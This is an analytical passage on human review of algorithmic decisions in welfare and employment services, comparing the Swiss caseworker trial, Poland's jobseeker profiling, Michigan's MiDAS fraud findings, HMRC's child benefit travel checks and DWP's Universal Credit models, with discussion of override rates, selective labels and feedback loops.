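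The researchers built the system from the records of about 460,000 people who had registered as jobseekers between 2001 and 2003. For each client, it predicted the number of months in stable employment over the next year under each of six to eight options. Employment counted as stable if it lasted at least three months. The paper gives this example of what a caseworker saw:

| Option | Predicted months in stable employment |
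|---|---|
| No programme for now | 6.7 |
| Computer skills training | 6.1 |
| Further training | 5.7 |
| Language skills training | 4.1 |
| Employment programme | 3.0 |
| Job search and personality courses | 2.7 |

The screen marked the statistically best options in green and the worst in red. In this example, "no programme" and computer training were both in the best group because the data showed no reliable difference between them. The researchers advised caseworkers to choose from the best group, but caseworkers could choose any programme and didn't have to open the predictions.

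Caseworkers looked at the predictions at least once for only 37% of their jobseekers, and 21 caseworkers (15%) never looked at any. Caseworkers in Geneva almost completely ignored the system, and the study's main results exclude that region.

To see whether the predictions changed decisions, the researchers checked which programme each jobseeker received within 90 days. They also calculated predictions for the control group's clients without showing anyone those predictions.

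| Share of jobseekers whose programme matched | Caseworker had access to predictions | Caseworker had no access |
|---|---|---|
| The top recommendation | 12% | 12% |
| Any option in the best group | 29% | 29% |

The 29% match rate was coincidence, because caseworkers who had never seen a recommendation matched it just as often. Without a control group, an agency might have mistaken the 29% for modest uptake. Someone choosing at random among six to eight options would match the top recommendation about 13% to 17% of the time.

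Caseworkers never opened most of the predictions, so these averages could have obscured a real effect in the cases where they did. Comparing opened and unopened cases directly would be misleading, because caseworkers chose which ones to open. The researchers instead assumed that a prediction could matter only if someone opened it. The difference between the two randomised groups then comes entirely from the opened cases, and dividing it by the share opened gives the effect in those cases. For example, if access had raised the match rate by 2 percentage points overall, viewing a prediction would have raised it by about 5. The estimates were zero for people already registered when the trial began, and slightly negative but not statistically significant for newcomers.

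Behncke and colleagues rule out that caseworkers were already choosing what the system recommended, because the control group's choices were very different from its recommendations. They suggest that caseworkers were overconfident or didn't want to help a tool that might later restrict their discretion. The survey of caseworkers' goals provides another possible explanation, since a caseworker who mainly wants to improve a client's personal situation has limited use for a forecast of months in work. Some forecasts also gave little guidance because they placed every option in the best group.

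The fear of losing discretion was not unusual. Canada developed a similar support system in the 1990s and promised staff full discretion over its use. The system never went into operation, partly because of worries about data security and partly because front-line staff thought it threatened their jobs.

The Swiss trial couldn't show whether following the predictions would have helped anyone find work, because caseworkers didn't follow them. Behncke and colleagues propose paying caseworkers to follow the recommendations in future pilots, though they accept that this might be inappropriate in a national system. The payments would allow a proper test of the model, but caseworkers would lose money whenever they departed from a recommendation because of something they knew about a client, and that knowledge is the main reason to involve them in the decision.

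Since 1994, American states' unemployment-insurance systems have ranked new claimants by the predicted chance that they will use up their benefits. The system, rather than a caseworker, automatically refers claimants to re-employment services, starting with those at highest risk, until the places run out. Behncke and colleagues cite a randomised study in Kentucky in which the system shortened benefit receipt by 2.2 weeks, while an analysis of state records elsewhere estimated reductions of up to half a week. These figures measure the effect of the referrals, not whether the ranking picked better candidates than caseworkers would have.

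### Poland's override rate

The Polish system introduced in 2014 sorted jobseekers into three profiles without predicting how a programme would affect them. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes a questionnaire with 24 items. The software filled in eight from existing records, and the counsellor completed the other 16 after interviewing the jobseeker. The software then calculated two totals, "distance from labour market" and "job readiness", and used them to assign the profile.

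People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of support. Those in the third, about one in three unemployed people, could not get any of the regular programmes. In theory they could join special programmes or receive outsourced services, but job centres rarely offered these. Jobseekers had no right to appeal their profile, so they depended on the counsellor to correct a mistake.

Counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of cases, according to a 2015 labour ministry report that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite. That is a share of all the profiles the software computed, including those that suited the person. *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that monitors automated decisions, puts the early rate at just under one in 100. Other published figures go no higher than 4%.

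The same report found that 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. This is consistent with the 0.58% override rate. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, so a counsellor who profiled each of them once and overrode results at that rate would have made one or two changes. About half of the counsellors therefore knew how to override a profile and had been willing to do it, but even they probably did it rarely.

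The low override rate probably doesn't reflect trust in the software. AlgorithmWatch reports an official evaluation in which 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, also found that counsellors were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it.

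### Why Polish counsellors rarely overrode

Earlier research on the Polish system contains examples of all four groups of factors in Sztandar-Sztanderska's 2025 study: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

The policy was ambiguous because the ministry wanted job centres to make more uniform decisions but also wanted counsellors to have the final say. Its training materials told counsellors they could change a profile if they sensed a discrepancy between a jobseeker's attitude and her answers. This presented the override as a defence against dishonest jobseekers, so a counsellor could easily have missed that it was also the jobseeker's main protection against a bad result.

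Counsellors had very little time. In December 2014 the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each item the counsellor had to complete. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. In many offices the computed profile was final, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment.

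The system made it easier for counsellors to accept a profile than to change it. They could accept it without giving a reason, but to change it they had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect. The system also displayed a warning in green that it recorded every change.

The way counsellors conducted the interview affected the result before the software calculated a score. Some only read the questions aloud, while others explained them in everyday language and steered the conversation. Counsellors also had to fit the answers into fixed categories. The software listed 22 possible obstacles to finding work, but did not include homelessness or a criminal record. For a homeless client, one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if she thought the main problem was the lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if she thought it was personal hygiene.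 Another asked whether the client also had one of the listed problems, such as poor health. Counsellors also sometimes made sure that a homeless person was assigned to the third profile, whatever the score.

A counsellor who chooses the answers can change a profile without overriding it. The 2022 study describes such workarounds as an invisible use of discretion. The override rate doesn't count them, so it understates counsellors' influence. They are a poor substitute for a proper review, though. Jobseekers couldn't see which answers the counsellor had ticked, and one man told the researchers that he didn't know which profile he had or even what the profiles were. When a counsellor steered a homeless person into the third profile, that person lost access to the regular programmes and had no way to challenge the counsellor's reasons.

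It is also unclear what a correct profile would have been. Internal ministry documents show that the developers adjusted the formula to divide unemployed people in fixed proportions, initially 20%, 60% and 20%, and did not estimate anyone's chances of finding work. The law required support appropriate to a person's needs. A counsellor could argue that a client needed a course which the third profile ruled out, but there was no prediction to check against later events. In Allegheny County, researchers could identify corrective overrides because they could recalculate the faulty scores, but they can't do that here.

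Pressure from outside the job centres ended the system. Campaigners obtained the scoring rules through the courts, and the national audit office found that the system could lead to discrimination. In 2018 the constitutional court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified what data the tool could use. The government then decided to abolish profiling by December 2019.

### Ignored advice and accepted defaults

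| | Swiss trial | Polish system |
|---|---|---|
| Software's output | Predicted result of each programme | One of three profiles |
| If the caseworker did nothing with it | She chose a programme as usual | The profile stood |
| Effort needed to depart from it | None | A written justification |
| Caseload | Up to about 150 jobseekers | 234 on average |
| What the output determined | Nothing | Which programmes the person could apply for |

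Swiss and Polish caseworkers behaved more alike than the figures suggest, because both mostly did what took the least effort. To use the advice, Swiss caseworkers had to log in, open the predictions and reconsider their plans, but they could ignore the predictions and carry on as before. Polish caseworkers had to do extra work to disagree with the algorithm.

Heavy caseloads may have contributed in both countries, but they can't explain why the results went in opposite directions, because a caseworker with too many clients has as much reason to skip optional advice as to accept a default. Monitoring alone doesn't explain the difference either. The Swiss software recorded every time a caseworker opened a prediction, yet many caseworkers never opened one. They didn't have to justify this to anyone, whereas Polish counsellors had to defend each override in writing.

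Polish counsellors may have reasonably doubted that an override would get a client a place. The third profile excluded people from so much that it might have been expected to encourage overrides, but moving someone to the second profile gave them only the right to apply. Funds were too short to help everyone who was eligible, and job centres received extra money for better results, which encouraged staff to choose the most promising candidates.

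The Swiss and Polish agreement rates are not comparable. Swiss caseworkers chose among six to eight options, and the control group showed how often they would have matched the software by coincidence. Polish counsellors supplied most of the answers behind each profile, and no control group assigned profiles without the software, so nobody knows how many of the profiles they accepted they would have chosen anyway.

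A comparison of two countries can't show which of these differences mattered most, particularly as one system was a short pilot and the other was national policy. The comparison between the Allegheny and Douglas County screeners has the same weakness. A cleaner test would give caseworkers in the same service the same recommendations and randomly vary whether each one is optional advice or a default they must override in writing. Tuite (2026) notes in *Digital Welfare & the Limits of Human Oversight* that employment services are increasingly turning to language models. Such a test would help these services decide how much effort it should take for a caseworker to disagree with a model.

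## Re-examined fraud cases and what investigators did with the flags

Nobody reassessed the jobseekers whose profiles Polish counsellors accepted, so nobody knows how many of those profiles were wrong. Agencies do reassess some fraud cases, usually after a scandal. They can then count how many of their old findings were wrong, and how many of those wrong findings an official had accepted.

This is stronger evidence than an override rate, but it is incomplete. The second reviewer may have new information or apply a different standard of proof, so a reversal doesn't always mean that the first reviewer was careless. Agencies also tend to reopen only cases that ended in a penalty, so they rarely re-examine false flags that an investigator noticed and dropped. In the notation used earlier, a review of penalties counts *E* − *C*, the errors that survived, but not *C*, the errors that officials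 corrected.

### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into fraud

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), partly to find people who had claimed benefits while working. The system followed logic trees, which are fixed chains of rules. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a ruling in a lawsuit by people whom the system had accused.

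The trouble began when MiDAS compared each claimant's weekly reports with the pay that employers had reported for a whole quarter. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS spread the quarterly total evenly over the weeks, even if the claimant had truthfully reported no income in some of them. Suppose a roofer earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight. Averaged over all 13 weeks, her pay is $500 a week, so she appears to have hidden eight weeks of work. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged annual income in much the same way.

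MiDAS then sent her a questionnaire. She had 10 days to reply, or 14 if she dealt with the agency on paper. If she missed the deadline, the system entered a finding of fraud by default. It could also enter that finding if she chose certain multiple-choice answers, and one question was whether she had intentionally given false information. A notice followed, and then automated debt collection.

Under Michigan law, fraud requires that the claimant caused an overpayment through an intentional and material misrepresentation. Neither an average wage nor a failure to respond is evidence of intent. Government Technology reports that MiDAS decided cases going back as far as 2007, so some people had to account for particular weeks from several years earlier. Many never saw the accusation because the agency sent it to an old address, and the finding became final if they didn't appeal within 30 days.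 In 2016, Michigan's Auditor General found that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people (FOX 17, *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*, 2016).

Staff could carry out any stage of the process except generating the questionnaire. The system labelled automatic steps "batch", but only an edit to the file could prove that a person had been involved, so an official who read everything and changed nothing left no trace. Even an edit didn't show how much of the file the official had read.

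### Michigan's reviews

The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone in August 2015, and then went back over its findings in stages.

The best-known result is a 93% error rate, which the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) gives for the whole system, although it comes from the first, partial review. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), the state had re-examined 22,427 of 53,633 flagged cases and found no fraud in 20,965. In May 2017, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave interim results for cases that staff had handled. That August, Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reported the final figures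 for both groups of cases.

| Review | Who made the original finding | Findings re-examined | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, partial | Computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
| May 2017, interim | Computer flag, some staff involvement | 14,454 | 6,872 (47.5%) |
| August 2017, final | Computer alone | 40,195 | about 34,200 (85%) |
| August 2017, final | Computer flag, then an investigator | 22,589 | about 9,900 (44%) |

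The best estimates are therefore 85% for automated findings and 44% for those that had gone to an investigator. They exclude 4,955 cases that people had already settled by appealing. The exact counts are somewhat uncertain, since the agency reported about 50,000 cases in May and 62,784 in August.

In most of the fraud findings the agency reversed, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. Many may still have owed money. The difference mattered to claimants because a fraud finding brought penalties on top of repayment and could lead to prosecution. The agency began refunding more than $20.8 million.

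### What the investigators added

The gap between 85% and 44% is about as close as public records come to a test of nominal review. Both groups of cases came from the same system, under the same law and in the same years, but only one group had been handled by a person. On the face of it, the investigators helped a good deal, but a fraud finding they had handled was still only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

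But nobody assigned cases to investigators at random. A claimant who never answered the questionnaire got an automatic finding, whereas Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) says the staff-handled cases had included contact with the claimant. The investigators may simply have received flags that were more often right.

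The missing cases make the investigators' performance even harder to judge. Suppose investigators catch 80% of false flags and never drop a true one. If 20 of every 100 flags are false, 4 false findings remain alongside 80 true ones, and the error rate is about 5%. If 80 are false, the same investigators leave 16 false findings alongside 20 true ones, and the error rate is 44%, the same as Michigan's. Investigators who caught no false flags would also have a 44% error rate if 44% of the flags they received were false. Michigan's error rate therefore shows that an investigator's involvement did not make a finding trustworthy, but we can't use it to judge how diligent the investigators were.

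In 72% of the staff-handled cases that the agency reversed in the interim review, it had averaged wages over a quarter, its own method until the US Department of Labor disallowed it. An investigator could have opened the roofer's file, checked that the software had divided $6,500 by 13 correctly, and confirmed the finding, because she would have been using the same rule that produced the error. To catch the mistake, she would have needed either the roofer's weekly pay slips or a reason to doubt the rule.

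Many of the other reversals depended on information that the investigator didn't have. In 15% of them, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, and in another 7.5% the information arrived after the original decision. The 5% in which there had been no overpayment are harder to excuse, because there can be no fraud without one.

A few people who had worked while claiming probably also had their fraud findings reversed, because the agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't. Reversing these findings was right, because the agency had to prove fraud and couldn't. But it means that 44% is the share of findings that the evidence didn't support, which differs slightly from the share of people who had done nothing wrong.

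### Travel records and child benefit in the UK

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Most parents who move abroad lose their entitlement, but HMRC may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday. So it asked the Home Office to check claimants against airline passenger data and flag those who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks.

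*HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, covers the scheme from its 2024 pilot onward. HMRC knew that the travel data couldn't establish where someone lived. Airlines record who intends to fly, so a passenger who cancels at the last minute can appear to have emigrated. In the pilot, experienced staff first looked for the claimant in Pay As You Earn, the system employers use to report wages and deduct tax. If she was still working in Britain after her supposed departure, they closed the case without contacting her.

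HMRC dropped this upfront check when it expanded the scheme in August 2025. It had planned to use experienced tax credit investigators, but they weren't available in time, so it used temporary staff. The PAYE check takes judgement, because the official has to allow for things like occupational pensions, foreign employers and company directors. HMRC decided it was too complicated for newcomers and moved it to the end of the enquiry. Staff made the decision at a workshop, without a formal risk assessment. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, later told MPs the purpose was to "streamline the process", according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

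HMRC stopped a family's child benefit as soon as it opened an enquiry, and then asked for proof of residence. For trips to most European countries, it sent a form with 73 questions. It stopped payments to parents who had flown out and come back by ferry, and to people in Northern Ireland who had returned through Dublin and across the land border. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate.

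HMRC told the National Audit Office that none of this was automated decision-making, because its staff suspended the payments manually. That may well be accurate, and it shows how little having a person involved can guarantee. The temporary staff had the authority to leave a payment alone, but they didn't do the check most likely to give them a reason to, because HMRC didn't think they were experienced enough.

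### How many of the families were entitled

Press reports said that 17,048 of the 23,794 families had turned out to be entitled. The number came from Marks, who gave it to the Treasury Committee in January 2026, but it was wrong. HMRC had mistakenly included cases that it had assessed but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), which summarises a letter Marks sent in March.

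In another letter to the committee, from September, Marks (2026) gives the latest count. By 27 July, HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases, confirming about 14,400 families (61%) as entitled and finding the other 9,300 ineligible. The earlier figure of 17,048 was for the end of December, and the corrected figure for that date is 12,800. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 families were entitled.

Even without the recording error, interim figures would have made the flag look much less accurate than it was. Only 8% of cases closed by the end of December were ineligible, compared with 41% by the end of February. Entitled families had good reason to reply quickly, so their cases closed first, while HMRC waited for people who didn't answer.

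The National Audit Office also compared the rollout with the pilot, using figures from April 2026.

| Outcome | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the PAYE check | 527 (13%), before payments stopped | 5,327 (22%), after payments stopped |
| Entitled after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Not entitled | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
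| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The missing check explains much of the harm, but less than the headlines suggested. When HMRC brought back a simplified version in the autumn, the check cleared 5,327 families whose payments had already stopped. The other 8,829 entitled families had no payroll record that would have confirmed their entitlement. The pilot had the same weakness on a smaller scale. Even with the check, HMRC suspended payments to 3,656 families, of whom 1,411 (39%) were entitled. HMRC considered the pilot a success because the other 61% were not entitled.

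The rollout was also a success of a kind for HMRC, which estimated savings of £60 million and by April 2026 had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. It tracked how many ineligible claims it found but had no targets for how it treated the other claimants. An agency that measures its investigators this way is unlikely to notice a wrong suspension until the people affected start calling, which is roughly how HMRC found out.

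The version that began in March 2026 restores the upfront check and gives families at least a month to reply before their payments stop. The time to reply probably matters more, because an entitled family that is wrongly flagged now only has to do some paperwork, provided that they see the letter. Almost half of the first 650 or so cases to close were ineligible, and if entitled families are again replying first, the final share of ineligible cases will be higher.

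### Does a flag bias the investigator?

An investigator who opens a file because a system flagged it already has a suspicion, which makes confirmation bias more likely. The Michigan and HMRC figures are weak evidence of this bias, though they are sometimes taken as signs of it.

A low confirmation rate is evidence against confirmation bias, since a biased investigator would confirm too many flags. If investigators clear 61% of the people they look at, the likelier explanation is that the flag was broad. HMRC's flag caught anyone who left by air and returned another way. A broad flag can still be useful. HMRC estimates that it loses about 2% of Child Benefit spending to fraud and error of every kind, so a flag that is right 39% of the time is a good place to start looking. The flag becomes harmful when the agency acts on it before anyone has checked the case.

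A high reversal rate on re-examination is a better reason to suspect bias, but the averaging rule offers a more mundane explanation for Michigan's. Some investigators may have failed to phone a claimant because they had already made up their minds, but they may just as easily have lacked time or a working number. We can't tell which from the reversals. The second reviewers also had reason to favor claimants, because the agency was publicly trying to rebuild trust.

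Much of the apparent confirmation in both schemes came from a default rule for people who didn't reply. Michigan treated their silence as fraud, while HMRC took it to mean that the family had left the country. In January Marks told the Treasury Committee that about 5,600 enquiries were open because the customer hadn't responded at all, and over the next two months the number of ineligible cases rose from 1,000 to 9,600. Most of those families may indeed have emigrated. But nobody weighed evidence about a family that sent none, so we can't use these cases to learn how investigators think.

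HMRC's figures depend on the standard of proof it used. After the complaints began, it let people confirm their entitlement by telephone without documents, which Marks called a "very high-trust model". HMRC believes this is why it found a smaller share of ineligible claims than in the pilot, and the National Audit Office agrees that the change probably made the check easier to pass. If so, some of the 14,400 weren't entitled, and some of the 9,300 may have been entitled but never opened the letter.

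Bias is a greater concern in the Dutch student grant checks, because investigators had to interpret what they saw in people's homes. Students could get a larger grant if they lived away from their parents. From 2012 the education agency, DUO, used a risk profile to help choose whom to visit. The profile gave higher scores to younger students, those in vocational education and those registered close to their parents' address. In 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination because the checks had fallen disproportionately on students with a migration background.

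The discrimination finding was about who got checked. If inspectors visit one group more often, they will find more fraud in that group even if they judge every room impartially. Sweden's Social Insurance Inspectorate similarly concluded in 2018 that the risk profiles used to select benefit claims for checking did not ensure equal treatment. Unequal selection is a serious fault in itself. Investigators may also have judged the selected people more harshly, for example by taking a tidy room for an unused one, but that is an inference and needs separate evidence.

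To get that evidence, an agency could give the same files to two groups of investigators and tell only one group that the system had flagged them. Or it could mix randomly chosen cases with the flagged ones, without saying which are which, and have a second team re-examine both. If investigators read the evidence fairly, they should make no more unfounded accusations in the flagged files than in random ones with similar evidence. HMRC was well placed to try this because its pilot began with a random sample of 200,000 claimants, but it investigated only those whom the travel data had matched.

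An agency can rarely hide a flag completely from the investigator in a live case, because she has to put the allegation to the claimant, but it could withhold the risk score. In Allegheny County, the staff who visit families don't see the score, though they know someone decided to send them. A fraud investigator could likewise learn that two wage records disagree without learning that the system rated the claimant high risk. Her finding would then be a more independent check on the flag, which is especially important if the agency later uses past findings to train a new model.

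## What happens when people review only the cases a system selects

A fraud investigator's finding closes a case and may also become a training example for the next model. But an agency gets these examples only from the cases it chose to examine. Its data then have selective labels, meaning they include an official's verdict on the reviewed claims but not on the rest.

When people review only the cases a system selects, even a perfect reviewer can't correct errors in the claims it passed over, as with the Dutch tax returns. And if the agency retrains its model on the reviewer's findings, the old model's selections affect what the new one learns.

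### Two groups with the same error rate

Suppose an agency pays benefits to two groups of 5,000 people, and 10% of the claims in each group are wrong. The system sends 800 claims from group A and 200 from group B to officials, who make no mistakes. Within each group, the system is no better than chance at picking out the wrong claims.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 500 | 500 |
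| Claims reviewed | 800 | 200 |
| Errors found | 80 | 20 |
| Errors found, as a share of reviewed claims | 10% | 10% |
| Errors found, as a share of all claims | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Errors nobody saw | 420 | 480 |

If the agency treats every unreviewed claim as correct, group A looks four times as error-prone as group B. Suppose the agency then trains a new model on these figures, and the model selects the 1,000 claims with the highest predicted risk for review. If the model can use only group membership to predict risk, all 1,000 come from group A. Officials find about 100 errors in group A and none in group B, so the apparent error rates become 2% and 0%, which seems to justify the selection.

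An agency could instead divide the reviews in proportion to the errors found. Group B would then get 200 reviews again, and the gap would stay the same however carefully the officials read the files.

Dividing the errors by the number of reviews gives the right answer here, 10% for both groups, only because the system picked claims at random within each group. A real system picks claims that look risky. If officials found 40 errors in group B's 200 most suspicious claims, that 20% would be a poor guide to the error rate among the other 4,800. Officials can avoid this problem by checking a random sample. With 500 randomly chosen claims from each group, they would expect to find about 50 errors in each, or 10%, with a 95% range of roughly 7% to 13%. The sampling would not systematically bias a model trained on those claims toward group A.

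### How a small difference can run away

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modeled what happens over many rounds with one police officer and two areas. Each day the officer visits one area, chosen at random with probability proportional to the number of crimes already recorded there. Any crime she finds is added to the record, which raises the chance that she will return.

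If both areas have the same crime rate, how her visits are divided in the long run depends on luck and on the initial records. If the rates differ at all, she eventually spends all her time in the area with more crime. With rates of 10% and 11%, she ends up making every visit to the second area, although it has only about 52% of the crime.

This shift can take a very long time, though. At those rates, the first area's record would have to grow about a million-fold for an even split to become 80:20. The split would change faster if an agency retrained its model each year on only that year's findings, because each round would multiply the ratio between the areas by 1.1, but reaching 80:20 would still take about 15 years. Larger differences in the true rates would speed up the shift, and a rule that reviews only the top-ranked cases can produce the same result in one round, as it did with groups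 A and B.

Retraining doesn't create a feedback loop if the data don't depend on where the system sent reviewers. In policing, residents' crime reports come closest to meeting this condition. Ensign and colleagues found that combining these reports with crimes officers discovered themselves reduced the distortion but didn't remove it. Hospital records served a similar purpose in the Colorado child-protection trial, because hospitals recorded injuries whether or not anyone had investigated the family.

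An agency can also correct for its own selection by giving less weight to errors found in groups it reviews more often. In the example above, a claim in group A had a 16% chance of review and one in group B had a 4% chance. Dividing the 80 errors found in group A by 0.16 and the 20 found in group B by 0.04 gives 500 errors in each group, which is correct. But this method requires a known chance of review for every claim, and it can't estimate errors in a type of claim that the system never selects.

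Police records from Oakland, California, show how much such data can differ from actual patterns of crime. Kristian Lum and William Isaac had used the records to simulate PredPol, a commercial program that predicts where crime will occur, and Ensign and colleagues reused them. One district had 609 recorded incidents and another had 7, a ratio of 87 to 1. Drug use in the first district was only about 1.6 times that in the second, according to estimates from public-health data. The estimates are rough, and drug use isn't the only reason to patrol a district, but a model trained on the raw records would treat the 87 to 1 ratio as accurate.

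When the simulated police relied only on their own discoveries, they ended up sending every patrol to the first district. Dividing patrols by estimated drug use would have sent 61% of them there, and with the correction the simulation settled near that figure. Correcting PredPol's input data also brought its predictions close to the right split, though they remained noisy.

### Targeted Case Review

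Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model to select claims for review in Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. Since 2022, its Targeted Case Review programme has re-examined claims already in payment. An agent asks the claimant for evidence of her circumstances and checks whether she is entitled to what she receives. The DWP recovers any overpayment and may prosecute or impose a penalty, according to CPAG's *DWP's targeted case review*. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports that staff had reviewed 1.15 million claims by March 2025, when around 6,000 people were working on the programme.

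The programme started with lower-risk claims from the pandemic. In December 2024, a minister, Andrew Western, told Parliament that the department did not use algorithmic risk scoring to choose cases (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2024). *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the department has since disclosed a trial of a machine-learning model for this purpose. Its permanent secretary, Dame Sarah Healey, said that the model helps officials prioritise cases, and a spokesperson promised that staff would always make the decisions. If the model learns from completed reviews, its training data will include a disproportionate number of claims from the pandemic.

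The spokesperson said the reviews had already saved £1.7 billion. The estimate for the period to March 2025 was £581 million, and the department expects the total to reach £13.6 billion by March 2030. A written statement in Parallel Parliament (2026) gives £14.6 billion by the end of 2030–31, but that figure also covers other measures, such as reminding claimants to confirm changes in their circumstances. These savings may justify the programme's cost, which Beyond the Vote (2026) puts at a planned £300–400 million a year. They don't show that the programme selects claims well, since an agency that reviews more than a million claims will find many errors however it picks them.

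About four in five reviews involve someone whose payments were right. IBTimes UK cites research by the Administrative Fairness Lab that puts the share of reviews finding an error at 21%. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) puts it at 20% for 2024–25, which was lower than the DWP had expected.

Whether 21% is a good result depends on what random selection would have found. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) says that the DWP overpaid 8.5% of Universal Credit spending in 2025–26, but that is a share of money and the 21% is a share of claims, so the two aren't comparable. The DWP has the data for a proper comparison, because it checks a sample of claims each year to produce its national statistics. The *Background information and methodology note* for a related set of statistics lists 3,998 Universal Credit claims in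 a recent sample. If the department published the share of those claims that were wrong, using the same definition as the reviews, anyone could see how much more often its targeting finds wrong claims than random selection would.

### Uneven flags on advance payments

Much more is public about an older DWP model used to detect fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which support new claimants until their first regular payment arrives. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an internal analysis from February 2024 that found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. In January 2025, Western told Parliament that the department's equality analysis had found "no issues of concern", according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2025).

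The Department for Work and Pensions published newer figures in *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering 2024–25. In the results selected here, 1 means the two groups fared equally.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that staff upheld the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
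| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | Others | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The clearest sign of over-flagging is among people aged 55 to 65. The model flagged them nearly three times as often as the comparison group, but staff upheld those flags little more than half as often. The DWP accepts that the model isn't working as well as it should for some age groups and plans to retrain it.

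The department uses a poor test of its model. It treats it as a good sign when a group's flag rate and the share of its flags that staff uphold are both higher or both lower than for other people. For people who reported an illness, both were lower. The lower flag rate doesn't fit the Administrative Fairness Lab's claim that the DWP's earlier tools flagged disabled people disproportionately (although not every reported illness is a disability). But staff upheld flags against people who reported an illness only about half as often, so those flags were more likely to be false. The difference in accuracy was greater still for couples.

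The results for nationality are harder to interpret. Flags were about equally accurate for UK and non-UK nationals, so the model may have been responding to a real difference in the number of fraudulent requests. But groups A and B also had equal accuracy and very unequal numbers of reviews, despite having no real difference between them. IMA (2026), a citizens' rights watchdog, says that the DWP showed it data confirming that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. If so, the disparity must come from other details of the claims.

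To settle the question, the DWP would need to know how much fraud the model misses in each group. It could find out from the random sample of low-risk requests that it also sends to staff. Staff don't see a risk rating and aren't told that the model generated a referral, which reduces the danger that a flag will bias their judgement. But the group-by-group tables in the assessment cover only flags, not missed fraud.

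The DWP uses the sample to claim that the model is 2.9 times as good at finding fraud as random selection. According to the assessment, the sample combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that meant half of each, with no weighting, fraud would be at least half as common in the sample as among high-risk requests, and the ratio couldn't exceed 2. The department must have weighted the results or drawn the same fraction of each kind.

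The assessment also measures the model's accuracy against staff decisions, counting a flag as correct if an official refused the advance. A wrongful refusal therefore makes the model look more accurate. The Department for Work and Pensions trained the model on past outcomes of this kind, according to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, its entry in the government's register of algorithms.

Even a model that beats random selection may find only a small part of the fraud. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that the Department for Work and Pensions' model directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. The department estimates fraud in advances at between nothing and £60 million a year. A summary of the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*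 (2026) attributes this wide range to the lack of a formal programme of random checks.

### What random checks cost

A random check puts people through a review although nobody suspects them of anything, which is a real intrusion, particularly for those who are ill or struggle with paperwork. But the DWP's statistical sample covers 0.07% of Universal Credit claimants, far fewer than Targeted Case Review does, and most people in targeted reviews also have correct claims. An agency can reduce the burden by checking its own records before contacting anyone. Random checks are much harder to justify in child protection, because an investigator would have to visit families whom nobody had reported or whose reports raised no concern.

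Random checks also find fewer errors per officer. If flagged claims are *k* times as likely to be wrong as randomly chosen ones, and the agency devotes a share *s* of its reviews to random claims, the number of errors it finds falls by a fraction *s*(1 − 1/*k*). With the DWP's figure of 2.9 for *k*, giving a tenth of reviews to random claims would reduce the number of errors found by just under 7%. For groups A and B there would be no reduction, because the targeting there was no better than chance, which the agency would have needed a random sample to discover.

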